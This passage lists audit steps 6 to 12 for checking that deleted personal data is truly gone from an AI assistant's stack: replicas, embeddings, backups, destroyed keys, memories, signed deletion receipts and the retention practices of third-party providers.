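6. Search the raw files and the replicas for the text and embeddings after the cleanup has run. Find a live record with the same tool first.
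7. Restore a backup from before the deletion on an isolated machine. Check that its encrypted records are unreadable, or that the restore procedure removes them before anybody can search. For unencrypted backups, record the date when the last one expires.
8. If the company destroyed a key, inspect the key store and its free space, and note when the last key backup expires.
9. Question the assistant about the facts in a new conversation, with the search on and then off, and read the full replies. Look through summaries and saved memories for the same facts in other words.
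10. Check what each receipt's signature covers, who holds the signing key, and whether an outsider can verify it. For a proof of absence, also check who compiled the list and whether the live search uses it.
11. Ask the database host, the embedding provider and the language model's provider what they keep and for how long, and compare their answers with the contracts.
12. Repeat the retrieval test after the next ingestion run and the next restore. In the report, name every place that nobody could inspect.
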